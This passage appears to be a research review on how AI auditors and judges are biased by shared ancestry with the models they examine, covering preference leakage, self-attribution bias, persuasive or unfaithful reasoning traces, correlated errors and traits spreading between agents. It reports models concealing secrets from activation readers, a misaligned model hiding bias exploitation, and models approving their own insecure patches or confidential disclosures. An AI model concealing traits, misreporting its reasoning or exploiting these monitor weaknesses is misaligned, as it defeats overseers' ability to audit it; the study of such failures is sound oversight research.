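The experiment should also test the oracle on its normal work, for example by asking it whether a second model is flattering its user while the first model's activations are still in the input. Two known tendencies of oracles could be mistaken for a cover-up. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" whatever the question, which gave an accuracy of 50%, no better than guessing, on one test of detecting sycophancy. The relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No" still separated the cases well, with a score of 0.83 where 0.5 is chance. Torrielli and colleagues found that oracles recovered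 secret words more often when they scored a list of candidates than when they answered freely, in the best case more than twice as often, because in free answers they gave generic words such as "secret" instead of the right one. Comparing probabilities across the two sets of activations would avoid mistaking either tendency for an effect of the examined model.

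## Having an auditor judge outputs and reasoning traces

Many auditors read the examined model's answers, actions or reasoning trace, but not its activations, and give a verdict, such as a risk score or a choice between two answers. Unless a developer has also fine-tuned the auditor on traces, the examined model has had no influence on the auditor's weights, and the auditor receives only text from it.

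An auditor that judges outputs and reasoning traces can be too lenient without having picked up any traits from the model it examines. It may have already shared the model's preferences and gaps in knowledge, or the text it reads may persuade it that a wrong answer is right. Only a change in the auditor's own behavior would therefore suggest that traits had transferred.

### Preference leakage

Developers often train a new model on answers written by an older one, then have the older model or one of its relatives score the new model. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that this can inflate the score. The paper considers three relationships between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers: they can be the same model, one can be fine-tuned from the other or trained on its outputs, or both can belong to the same family, such as GPT.

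In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a copy of a smaller base model on each set of answers, so each large model had its own student. The large models then acted as judges and compared the students' answers in pairs.

Let $W(i,j)$ be the share of comparisons that the student of model $i$ wins when model $j$ is the judge. For two models, the average win rate of the first one's student is

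$$A(i,j) = \frac{W(i,i) + W(i,j)}{2},$$

and the preference leakage score measures how far each judge lifts its own student above that student's average:

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W(i,i) - A(i,j)}{A(i,j)} + \frac{W(j,j) - A(j,i)}{A(j,i)}\right).$$

For example, on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o preferred its own student to Gemini's in 55.1% of comparisons, while Gemini preferred GPT-4o's student in only 36.8%. The average for GPT-4o's student is therefore 45.95%. Gemini's student won 63.2% with Gemini as judge and 44.9% with GPT-4o, an average of 54.05%. Each judge put its own student 9.15 points above average, so the score is

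$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{9.15}{45.95} + \frac{9.15}{54.05}\right) \approx 18.4\%.$$

When the students are about equally good and there are no ties, the score is close to the plain difference between the two judges, which here is 18.3 points.

Averaged over two benchmarks, the pair GPT-4o and Gemini scored 23.6% with students built on Mistral-7B and 27.9% with students built on Qwen2.5-14B. Llama and Gemini scored 16.4% and 21.9%, and GPT-4o and Llama scored close to zero. Each score is for a pair of judges, so it doesn't show which one is biased. People also compared answers to 100 of the questions, and measured against their verdicts, Gemini favoured its students most and Llama least. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 11%, so Gemini's bias isn't the whole explanation.

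The closer the relation, the larger the bias. These are the averages for GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral students:

| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had trained on the judge's answers to the same prompts | 19.3% |
| The writer had trained on the judge's answers to other prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
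| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

Bias was lowest on mathematical questions, which have a definite answer, and higher on more open tasks such as writing and programming. Judges generally favoured smaller students more, but not in strict order of size. Among Qwen2.5 students, the score was 31.1% at 0.5 billion parameters, 35.4% at 3 billion and 27.9% at 14 billion. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn recurring surface features, such as formatting.

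Their other tests support this. When another model rewrote the students' answers to remove their style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting had nearly the same effect. Yet when asked to recognise their own students' answers, the judges did no better than guessing. A small classifier trained to tell three students apart named the right one 82.4% of the time. The text therefore contains cues that affect the judge's choice, even though the judge can't say whose text it is reading.

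The judge's weights do not change in these experiments, and its preferences don't depend on the student. The student changes by learning to write in a way the judge already favoured. This is contamination through ancestry, and the influence runs in the opposite direction from disposition transfer. It matters for an audit when the examined model has trained on text from the auditor or a related model, which is common inside a company that uses its older models to produce training data. The auditor will then tend to rate the examined model's style too highly, especially on questions where quality is a matter of taste.

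### Favouring one's own answers and one's own family

A model may prefer its own answers to other models' because its answers are better. To separate self-preference from quality, researchers have to compare how different judges rate the same answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) does this for medical questions. Every judge, including models whose answers rarely came first, ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Revealing who had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding the names would not have been much of a safeguard. Labels may matter more in other settings, since *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that they can bias judges in both directions.

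Differences in answer quality can also distort measures of family preference, where a judge favours answers from other models in its family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports 9,312 judgments from four families of open models, with no judge rating its own answers. Comparing how different judges rate the same answers controls for quality. By this measure, every family favoured itself, by between 3.4 points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma. Yi's answers, for example, received 49.7% of the available support from the Yi judge and 42.1% on average from the other three. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others is less reliable, because the families' answers differ in quality. Qwen wrote the best answers in the set and Yi the worst, so this comparison makes the Qwen judge look biased by 16 points and the Yi judge look unbiased.

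Familiarity may explain much of this. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, per token, as text from other families. Accounting for predictability shrank the family effect by 61%, although Awuni and colleagues don't claim that predictability is the cause.

Recent results on newer models and other tasks mostly agree. In *CAREBench* (2026), which tests answers for risks to children, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly less likely to find an answer unacceptable if it came from their own family. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in all the judges it tested on tasks with images, and some family preference. But in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge was 2.78 points harsher on its own family's feedback than the other judges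 were.

These results all reflect prior likeness. The judges already have the preference, and the experiments give no reason to think that reading the answers creates it. The child-safety result is the most worrying for an auditor, because the bias made judges more tolerant of possibly harmful answers, not just of a familiar style.

### Judging an action in the conversation that produced it

Some coding agents review their own changes before submitting them. In this arrangement the auditor and the examined model are the same model, and often in the same conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models to see whether that affects the review. They kept the action the same and changed where the model met it:

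- In the baseline, the action appears in a user's message in a fresh conversation.
- In the previous-turn version, it appears as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asks for a rating.
- In the same-turn version, the model produces the action and rates it in a single response.

The clearest results come from code, where tests can establish whether a patch works. Khullar and colleagues measured how well a model's ratings separated working patches from failing ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. For patches written by GPT-5, AUROC was 0.99 when GPT-5 rated them in a fresh conversation, 0.92 in the previous-turn version and 0.89 in the same-turn version. GPT-5 therefore put about one pair in a hundred in the wrong order in a fresh conversation and about eleven in a hundred in the same-turn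 version. Ratings of failing patches rose, while ratings of working patches stayed roughly the same.

In another experiment, comments planted in the code induced models to write insecure patches. In one setting, self-attribution made a model five times more likely to approve such a patch. Some ratings also reversed sharply. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but at 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving a model more room to reason made no consistent difference.

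Telling the model that it had written the patch had little effect, usually less than half a point on a ten-point scale. The bias appeared when the conversation's layout implied authorship, and was strongest when the model had actually produced the action. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the self-attributing layouts, AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer who tests a monitor on a fixed collection of other models' actions could therefore miss the problem.

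This bias is the limiting case of prior likeness, because the auditor and the model it examines are the same model. It depends on how the context is laid out, and putting the action into a fresh context removes the implication that the auditor wrote it. In self-preference, a model chooses its own answer over a different one and may be right to. Here both ratings are of the same patch, so quality and style can't explain the gap. Persuasion can't explain it either, because the patch comes with no added argument for it, and neither can transfer, because there is no second model to pick up a disposition from.

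A separate auditor in its own conversation should be largely safe from this. But developers have a reason to let an auditor continue from the examined model's conversation, because reusing its stored computation takes less processing. If that auditor is a fine-tuned copy of the examined model, it would see a transcript presented as its own words and much like one it could have written. Khullar and colleagues didn't test that case. They found that the bias mostly disappears between different models, but this is only partly reassuring about two copies that differ by an adapter.

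### When the reasoning trace is wrong

A reasoning trace gives a judge more evidence, but it is also an argument for its final answer. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had judges decide whether answers were correct, first from the answer alone and then with the trace. In one test, Qwen3-8B answered 23.2% of 500 factual questions correctly. The table shows the share of wrong answers that the judges accepted and the share of right answers that they rejected.

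| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without trace | With trace | Right answers rejected, without trace | With trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19% | 57% | 25% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The weaker judges accepted far more wrong answers after seeing the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught most of the errors, but it also rejected nearly half of the right answers, apparently because it reacted to flaws in the reasoning. The last two columns are rough because only about 116 answers were right. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the traces, every judge accepted answers more often, and the strong judges lost their advantage. Mistakes are harder to see in a more capable model's reasoning, and developers usually face this problem when they audit a new model with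 an older one.

Fluency accounts for part of the effect. On a separate set of answers, Tu and colleagues put true but irrelevant statements, such as the length of the Earth's orbit, at the start of each trace. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, although the reasoning about the question was unchanged. Putting the same statements at the end lowered it only to 39.2%. The judges had to answer without reasoning first, and they might do better if they could check each step.

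Tu and colleagues also had Qwen models judge their own answers immediately after giving them. The models accepted these answers about as often as when they judged the answer and trace from outside. In the coding experiments, it made a clear difference whether a model judged its own work in the same conversation. The results may differ because the outside judge here had already read the full trace, and if the trace was persuasive, having written the answer may have had little further effect. The models and tasks were also different.

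These traces were honest attempts that went wrong, but a trace can also misreport what the model did. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that unfaithful reasoning raised judges' false approvals of web agents by up to 90%, even though the agents' actions were unchanged, and that warning the judges helped only partly. No single judge is best at catching bad reasoning, since the ranking of judges depended on the task in *C2-Faith* (2026), a benchmark of traces with broken or missing steps.

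In all three studies, the examined model persuades the judge to accept a particular answer. Nobody tested whether the judge then behaved differently in other ways, and there is no obvious reason why it should. The practical harm is still considerable. If an examined model tends to overstate its successes, its traces will too, and an auditor that believes them will report the successes as real. Its report would look much like one from an auditor that had picked up the habit of overstating.

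### Models that make the same mistakes

A judge also needs to know something the examined model doesn't, or it will accept the examined model's errors as correct. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models share their errors. Plain agreement would be misleading, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. They therefore compare the agreement they observe, $c_{\text{obs}}$, with the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy, $c_{\text{exp}}$:

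$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Suppose two models each give the right option an average probability of 0.7 on questions with four options. Independent models would both choose the right option with probability $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$, and the same wrong option with probability $0.3 \times 0.3 / 3 = 0.03$, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.52. If the models actually agree with probability 0.76, then $\kappa$ is $0.24/0.48 = 0.5$. If they agree only as often as independent models with the same accuracy would, $\kappa$ is 0.

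Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers to difficult questions without seeing the solutions. The judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of that reflects accuracy, since a good model resembles a good judge. After they controlled for accuracy, the correlations were still 0.35 to 0.65 and significant for every judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was ten percentage points more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions.

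The similarity extends across developers, and Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend, and finds that when two models are both wrong, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they share a developer or an architecture. In a small sample of 46 science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found six that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got wrong.

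*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 in the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. This probably overstates how alike the models are, because the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. A surprising event therefore makes all reasonable forecasts wrong in the same direction. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular misconception.

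Shared mistakes are another similarity that predates the audit, and they can make it look as if the auditor picked up a blind spot from the examined model. If an auditor overlooks a false claim about medicine, it may have held the same false belief before it read the transcript. Choosing a judge from an unrelated model family should reduce the problem, but these results suggest it would not remove it.

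### Traits that spread through text

The experiments closest to transfer through text alone use groups of agents, not auditors. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) set up a chain of six agents, all running on Qwen2.5-7B. They gave the first agent a preference for a number that also makes this model more likely to name a particular animal as its favourite. The agents then passed messages down the chain, and the researchers discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal. When the animal was the lion, the second agent named it on average about six times as often as in conversations about random numbers, and the sixth agent about twice as often. By the sixth agent, the effect had faded for most animals and was statistically significant for only three of ten.

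This fits the definition of disposition transfer at run time better than anything in the research on judges, because the agents' weights were fixed, the messages never named the preference, and there was a proper control. But the number probably affects the model whoever writes it, so the later agents may have been reacting to the number and not to anything else about the first agent. Weckbecker and colleagues also asked about animals with the messages still in each agent's context, so they didn't show that any effect would last without them. The effect was very small for truthfulness, a trait closer to what an auditor's developers would care about. Numbers chosen to make the first agent more or less truthful changed its accuracy on a test of common misconceptions by 1.0 percentage point on average, and the third agent's by 0.4.

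Small effects can add up within a single prompt. If twenty details each raise the log-odds of "yes" by 0.2, they raise the total by 4, which takes a probability of 50% to 98%. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) combined many irrelevant details that each slightly favoured one answer to a question. By choosing among paraphrases of an irrelevant story, they moved Qwen3-8B's answer to a moral question from a 94% probability of "no" to a 99.9% probability of "yes". Prompts designed for one model often pushed others the same way.

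Boix-Adsera and Tessler describe this as an in-context analogue of subliminal learning, but they selected the details to produce the answer they wanted. In an ordinary transcript, thousands of small wording choices presumably push a judge in different directions and mostly cancel out. They would add up only if the examined model's trait affected its wording in a consistent way that also favoured one verdict. That is conceivable when the two models share a base, since the same trait in both may be linked to the same words, but Boix-Adsera and Tessler didn't look for it. One result is evidence against it. When Li and colleagues put a few of a large model's answers into a student's prompt as examples instead of training on them, the preference leakage score was slightly negative, at −2.7%, so the student evidently didn't pick up the style that judges favour from a few examples.

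Agents can also adopt a goal because another agent openly recommends it. In *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), one of six coding agents had instructions to spread an idea, such as a love of whales. Other agents adopted it, wrote software for interpreting whale calls and recorded the new interest in their memory files. This persuasion also amounts to transfer, because the agents acted on the idea themselves and passed it on. In a second set-up, agents saved the idea to files, read the files after their context had been wiped, and spread it again.

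The same study gives several reasons to expect less of this in an audit. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones. A doctrine of AI supremacy took hold among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. A short warning in the system prompt made agents almost immune, and agents with their own task were less susceptible than idle ones. Papadopoulos and colleagues had to refine the messages over many rounds to make them spread, whereas an examined model normally isn't trying to convert its auditor.

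An auditor has a task and can easily be warned about persuasion, so there seems to be little risk that a strong model doing a single audit would be openly persuaded to adopt a new goal. The risk is larger when several auditors work together or keep notes. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) found that one persuasive agent could shift the beliefs of many others, partly through agents that only relayed its message. An auditor might therefore accept an examined model's account of itself from another auditor's summary, without having read the original transcript.

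## Choosing the auditor's base model

A developer can build the auditor from the examined model itself, an earlier checkpoint of that model, or a model from another family. A copy of the examined model can interpret its activations with little training, but it starts with every disposition the audit is supposed to find. A model from another family shares fewer of those dispositions, but it needs the activations translated, which may lose information. How an earlier checkpoint compares depends on how the examined model has changed since that checkpoint.

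The developer also has to decide which model's activations the reader will train on, because independent starting weights are not enough to keep the reader independent. All of Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles started from ordinary Qwen3-8B, yet their success at naming a hidden word fell from 94% to 71% when the training activations came from a secretive model, and to 35% when that model hid the same word the oracle had to name.

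### How well models explain themselves

The main argument for using a close copy is privileged access, the hypothesis that a model can be trained to explain its own internal computations more accurately than other models can. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this on three tasks. For each task, they left the examined model unchanged, fine-tuned a copy of it to explain the original, and compared that copy with other models fine-tuned on the same examples.

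In the first task, each explainer received a direction from the activation space of Llama-3.1-8B in place of a word and described the kind of text that activates it. The explainers trained on sparse autoencoder features that already had descriptions. To test them on features left out of training, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini rate how well each new description matched the existing one. The researchers also tested the explainers on whole activations, which the training hadn't included. Those have no existing descriptions, so another model used the explainer's description to predict where in a text the direction would be active, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. Both scores are out of 100.

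| Explainer | Similarity of its activations to those of Llama-3.1-8B | Unseen features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Same model | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 97% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 21% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |

Close relatives did about as well as the model itself, while a Llama nearly nine times larger did worse. On whole activations, Qwen scored below 38.9, the score of a simple lookup that reused the description of the most similar training feature.

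Part of this gap comes from converting activations between models. The 70B model needed a linear projection to convert the smaller model's activations to its own format. It scored only 12.6 on whole activations when that projection started from random numbers, compared with the 33.8 in the table when Li and colleagues first fitted the projection to align the two models' activations. Qwen had no fitted projection, so its score probably understates what a reader from another family can do.

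A close copy helps most when training examples are scarce. With 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8% of the training set, the Llama-3.1-8B explainer reached 71% of its final score on unseen features, compared with 35% for Qwen.

In the other two tasks, the explainer predicted what a model would do. In one, the researchers ran a model on a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer predicted whether and how the answer would change. In the other, the researchers added a hint such as "The answer is B" to a multiple-choice question, and the explainer predicted what the model would answer without the hint. The table gives the share of predictions that were exactly right.

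| Examined model | Explainer | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7% | 56.7% |

The explainer received only text in the task with hints, so poor translation can't explain those results. A copy of Qwen probably predicts Qwen's answers well because it would give similar answers itself. The task with replaced activations also supports this explanation, since a Qwen explainer trained without the inserted activation still predicted 59.9% of Qwen's outcomes, more than a Llama explainer did with it.

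So a good part of privileged access seems to come from similarity to the examined model, not from reading its internal states better. The similarity that helps a copy predict the examined model also gives it the same dispositions, which is a drawback in an audit. These experiments can't show how much harm that does, because none of the examined models had been trained to hide anything.

### Explanations that help predict behaviour

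Models also seem to have some privileged access without special training. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models for yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and for an explanation of each. Another model then predicted what the first would say about a similar case, such as a patient who differed only in age. It predicted once without the explanation and once with it. If $a_0$ and $a_1$ are its accuracies without and with the explanation, the benefit is

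$$\text{NSG} = \frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0},$$

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 80% removes a third of the errors, so the NSG (normalized simulatability gain) is 33%. Across the 18 models it ranged from 11% to 37%.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether this benefit depends on which model gives the explanation. They replaced each explanation with one from a different-family model that had given the same answer. The models making the predictions came from yet other families.

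| Family | NSG with the model's own explanation | With an outside explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations were better than those from unrelated models in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Some of that advantage may come from having access to their own reasoning traces, but the Gemma models don't produce traces and still had an advantage. The outside explanations still kept between 88% and 95% of the benefit, so on ordinary questions a developer loses little by having an unrelated model explain an answer.

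The NSG is an average, so it doesn't show how badly some explanations failed. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It let the car continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would avoid taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question, so an auditor from another family could conceivably have found GPT-5.2's explanation reasonable.

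Mayne and colleagues tested models that had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons. A model with an incentive to conceal something could use its privileged access to write a more convincing false explanation, in which case the advantage they measured would not help an auditor.

### Reading activations from another family

The best evidence for readers from other model families comes from *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), which uses one language model to read activations from several others. The reader, which the paper calls a decoder, never receives the text the examined model processed, only a question and a set of soft tokens, which are vectors that take the place of words in its input. A small network called an adapter produces these vectors from a single activation. The preferred adapter expands the activation into eight intermediate vectors, then uses attention with trained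 queries to extract the information for the soft tokens.

Training has two stages. In the first, the reader's weights stay frozen while the adapter learns to produce soft tokens from which the reader can reproduce the original text. If $h_i$ is the examined model's activation after tokens $t_0, \dots, t_i$, and $A(h_i)$ stands for the soft tokens, the adapter learns to reduce

$$-\frac{1}{i+1}\sum_{j=0}^{i}\log p\big(t_j \mid A(h_i),\, t_0,\dots,t_{j-1}\big).$$

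This is low when the reader assigns a high probability to each token of the text. In the second stage, the adapter and a LoRA adapter on the reader train together on about 950,000 questions and answers, such as what a person's profession was or what a passage is mainly about.

A developer who already has a trained reader can use adapter-only transfer, which takes less compute. This method trains only a new adapter on the new model's activations and keeps the reader and its LoRA frozen, so the reader's own weights never change in response to the model it examines.

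The table shows how well different readers answered questions about activations from Llama-3.1-8B. The scores measure how closely an answer matches the meaning of the reference answer, and higher is better.

| Reader | All questions | Questions about facts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained in both stages | 0.379 | 0.421 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained in both stages | 0.369 | 0.402 |
| Qwen3-4B, with only a new adapter | 0.346 | 0.381 |
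| Activation oracle built on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.362 | 0.397 |

The smaller Qwen model read Llama's activations nearly as well as Llama did. The gap was most consistent on factual questions, where small translation errors most easily spoil the answer. With Qwen3-14B as the reader, the overall score rose to 0.388, slightly above Llama's own, so a more capable reader can make up for being unrelated to the model it reads. Freezing the reader lowered accuracy slightly here but not in the opposite direction. When Qwen3-4B read its own activations, it scored 0.344 after the full training and 0.347 with only a new adapter and a LoRA first trained on Llama's activations.

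An unrelated reader can also take less compute to train if it is smaller than the model it examines. Training a 12-billion-parameter model to read itself took 33.6 GPU-hours for one pass through the data in both stages. A 4-billion-parameter reader took 14.3 GPU-hours, but its validation loss was higher (1.659 versus 1.600). The researchers store the activations beforehand, so the larger model doesn't have to stay in memory. However, each layer of each examined model needs its own adapter.

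These results seem to contradict those of Li and colleagues, who found that Qwen was far worse than Llama at describing Llama's activations. One likely reason is that *Universal Activation Verbalizer* devotes a training stage to the translation. Another is that its questions are easier for a different model to answer, because they concern the text the examined model has just read. Two competent models that read the same news report will both represent its subject, but they may respond differently to a misleading hint. A copy of Qwen predicted Qwen's responses to hints much better than Llama did.

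None of the questions tests whether a reader can find a hidden goal or anything else the examined model conceals. The texts are also short, at most 64 tokens. The reader often gets details wrong even when it shares the examined model's weights. When Qwen3-4B read its own activations, two language-model judges rated 64% to 70% of its answers about facts at least partly right on the topic, but only 24% to 30% at least partly right on the details. For example, when the text reported that Syria was moving its security forces out of parts of Lebanon, the reader described Lebanese forces entering a refugee camp.

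Adapter-only transfer doesn't make the reader fully independent either, because the new adapter still trains on the examined model's activations. If a secret appears in nearly all of them, the adapter could learn to leave it out of the soft tokens, much as the leaf oracle seems to have learned to ignore its word. The frozen reader would then never receive the secret. Training the adapter on activations from an earlier checkpoint might prevent this, but the researchers didn't test secretive models.

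### Readers built from an ancestor

Suppose a developer is suspicious of the training that took a model from checkpoint A to checkpoint B. The developer can build a reader from A, train it only on A's activations, and use it to examine B. A trait that first arose between A and B can't be in the reader's weights, and the reader can't have learned from B's activations to ignore anything. The reader can probably still interpret B's activations, because fine-tuning usually leaves most of a model's representations in place.

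Karvonen and colleagues built all their oracles this way, including those that recovered some of the secret words. Another of their tests shows more clearly that an oracle can recover information that the model it was built from never had. They fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 fictional people, ran the models on only "My name is" and one of the names, and asked the oracle about details such as that person's favourite food. Oracles for the open models answered about 14% of these questions correctly, compared with about 5% for models without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly.

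Natural language autoencoders also seem to transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report in an appendix. They typically build the autoencoders for their most capable models from a Claude model that has just finished supervised fine-tuning or is early in reinforcement learning. These autoencoders also appear to work on the pretrained model and on other branches of its training. They say they didn't study this carefully, and they give no figures, so this is a useful observation from practice but weak evidence of how far transfer extends.

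Li and colleagues' results also support choosing a closely related model, since Llama-3-8B explained its successor as well as the successor explained itself. However, Llama-3-8B had been trained on descriptions of the successor's features. The results therefore show that a developer can start from an older model without losing accuracy, but not whether this holds when the training activations also come from an older model.

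Using an ancestor can save compute compared with both alternatives, because a single reader can serve many later versions. The oracle for Llama-3.3-70B took 90 hours of H200 GPU time to train, and a developer could use it on every fine-tuned variant instead of training a new one for each.

The approach fails if checkpoint A already had the trait, because the auditor would inherit it too. A tendency to flatter users, for example, might come from the pretraining text or from an earlier round of training on people's preferences. Starting from an older checkpoint reduces this risk but puts more training between the auditor and the model it examines.

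That separation causes the other main failure, in which B's representations have drifted too far for the reader to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their fine-tuned models differed from the originals in only a few respects, while realistic post-training changes much more. A developer can check for drift by running the same ordinary texts through A and B and comparing the reader's accuracy on the two sets of activations. Much lower accuracy on B's activations would mean that the reader can no longer interpret them well. But a reader could pass this check and still miss whatever is new in B, since ordinary texts mostly exercise what A and B have in common. The fictional biographies may be an example, because the fine-tuned models could answer more than 80% of open-ended questions about the people. But some of those facts may not have been present in the activations for a name.

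The choice of checkpoint can matter a lot when auditing the misaligned Haiku 3.5, which learned about the fictitious Oxford study before it learned to exploit the biases and conceal this. An auditor built from a checkpoint before both stages would have learned nothing about the study, so any mention of it would have to come from the activations, but the auditor might also fail to recognise the idea. One built from a checkpoint between the stages would have learned about the study but not practised concealment, though it might mention the study because of its own training. Using both would help, because the auditor from the earlier checkpoint could confirm what the other reported.

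In a real audit, the developer often won't know when a trait appeared, and an outside auditor may not be able to get earlier checkpoints. If they are available, an ancestor that trained only on its own activations looks like the best default, with a reader from another family as a check for traits the ancestor may have inherited. Confirming this would require comparing a copy, an ancestor and an unrelated reader on the same hidden trait, which nobody has done yet.

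### Tracing ancestry through a whole audit

An automated audit uses other models besides the reader, and these may also be related to the examined model. In the audit of the misaligned Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude models did nearly all the work.

| Step | Model | How shared ancestry could matter | What an unrelated model would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the warm-start summaries | Claude Opus 4.5 | It leaves out things that it considers unremarkable | New summaries of the same texts |
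| Describing activations | Copies of the misaligned Haiku 3.5 | The reader starts out with the trait | An adapter, more training and probably some lost detail |
| Investigating | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | It doesn't think to ask about habits of its own | A possibly weaker agent, or sharing confidential material with another company |
| Grading the reports | Claude Opus 4.6 | It is lenient towards a relative's report | Grading the saved reports again |

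The grader is the easiest to replace, because it needs only the finished reports and a rubric. Model graders tend to favour text from their own model family, so Opus 4.6 may have graded Sonnet 4.6's reports too generously. That could raise all the success rates, but it should have little effect on the comparison between tools, because Sonnet 4.6 investigated and Opus 4.6 graded with every set of tools. To reduce grading errors, two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rubric until Opus 4.6's grades matched theirs. Because they tuned the rubric on those reports, the match doesn't show how well it worked on others. A new grader would need the same calibration, which would perhaps take a few days.

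Replacing the model that writes the summaries is also fairly easy, since the new model needs only text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues limited the influence of their summarizer, Opus 4.5, by using mostly raw text of the kind found in pretraining data. They reasoned that this text contains no assistant for Opus 4.5 to second-guess, so the model's biases might do less harm. But about 5% of the training text consisted of transcripts from earlier Claude models, so replacing Opus 4.5 would not entirely remove Claude's influence.

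The investigating agent also works from text, so in principle any capable model could be used. But a developer may be reluctant to send an unreleased model's answers and internal states to a competitor. Running an open-weight model on the developer's own computers avoids that problem, but the best ones are some months behind. The replacement also can't have prior knowledge of the answer. The researchers chose Sonnet 4.6 because it had no knowledge of the paper that introduced the misaligned model, and a model from another company could well have been trained on that paper.

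Replacing the reader takes more compute than replacing any other part. For an autoencoder on Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, or about 576 GPU-hours. A verbalizer and reconstructor built from an unrelated model would need at least a comparable run. They would first need training to translate activations in both directions, because the verbalizer has to read the examined model's activations and the reconstructor has to produce them. Starting from ordinary Haiku 3.5 would have been much simpler. It has the same architecture, so training would have taken about the same compute, and the reader's starting weights would not have contained the planted trait.

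The success of this audit is only weak evidence that it would catch a trait shared by all Claude models. Researchers had planted the misalignment in one copy of Haiku 3.5, and there is no reason to think the other three models had it. If the whole family had shared it, Opus 4.5 might have left it out of the summaries, Sonnet 4.6 might have treated it as normal, and Opus 4.6 might not have marked down a report for omitting it. Replacing only the grader wouldn't help much in that case, because a grader can't credit a finding that isn't in the report. It would be better to replace the investigating agent first, since it decides which oddities to pursue and can question the examined model directly, without relying on the reader.

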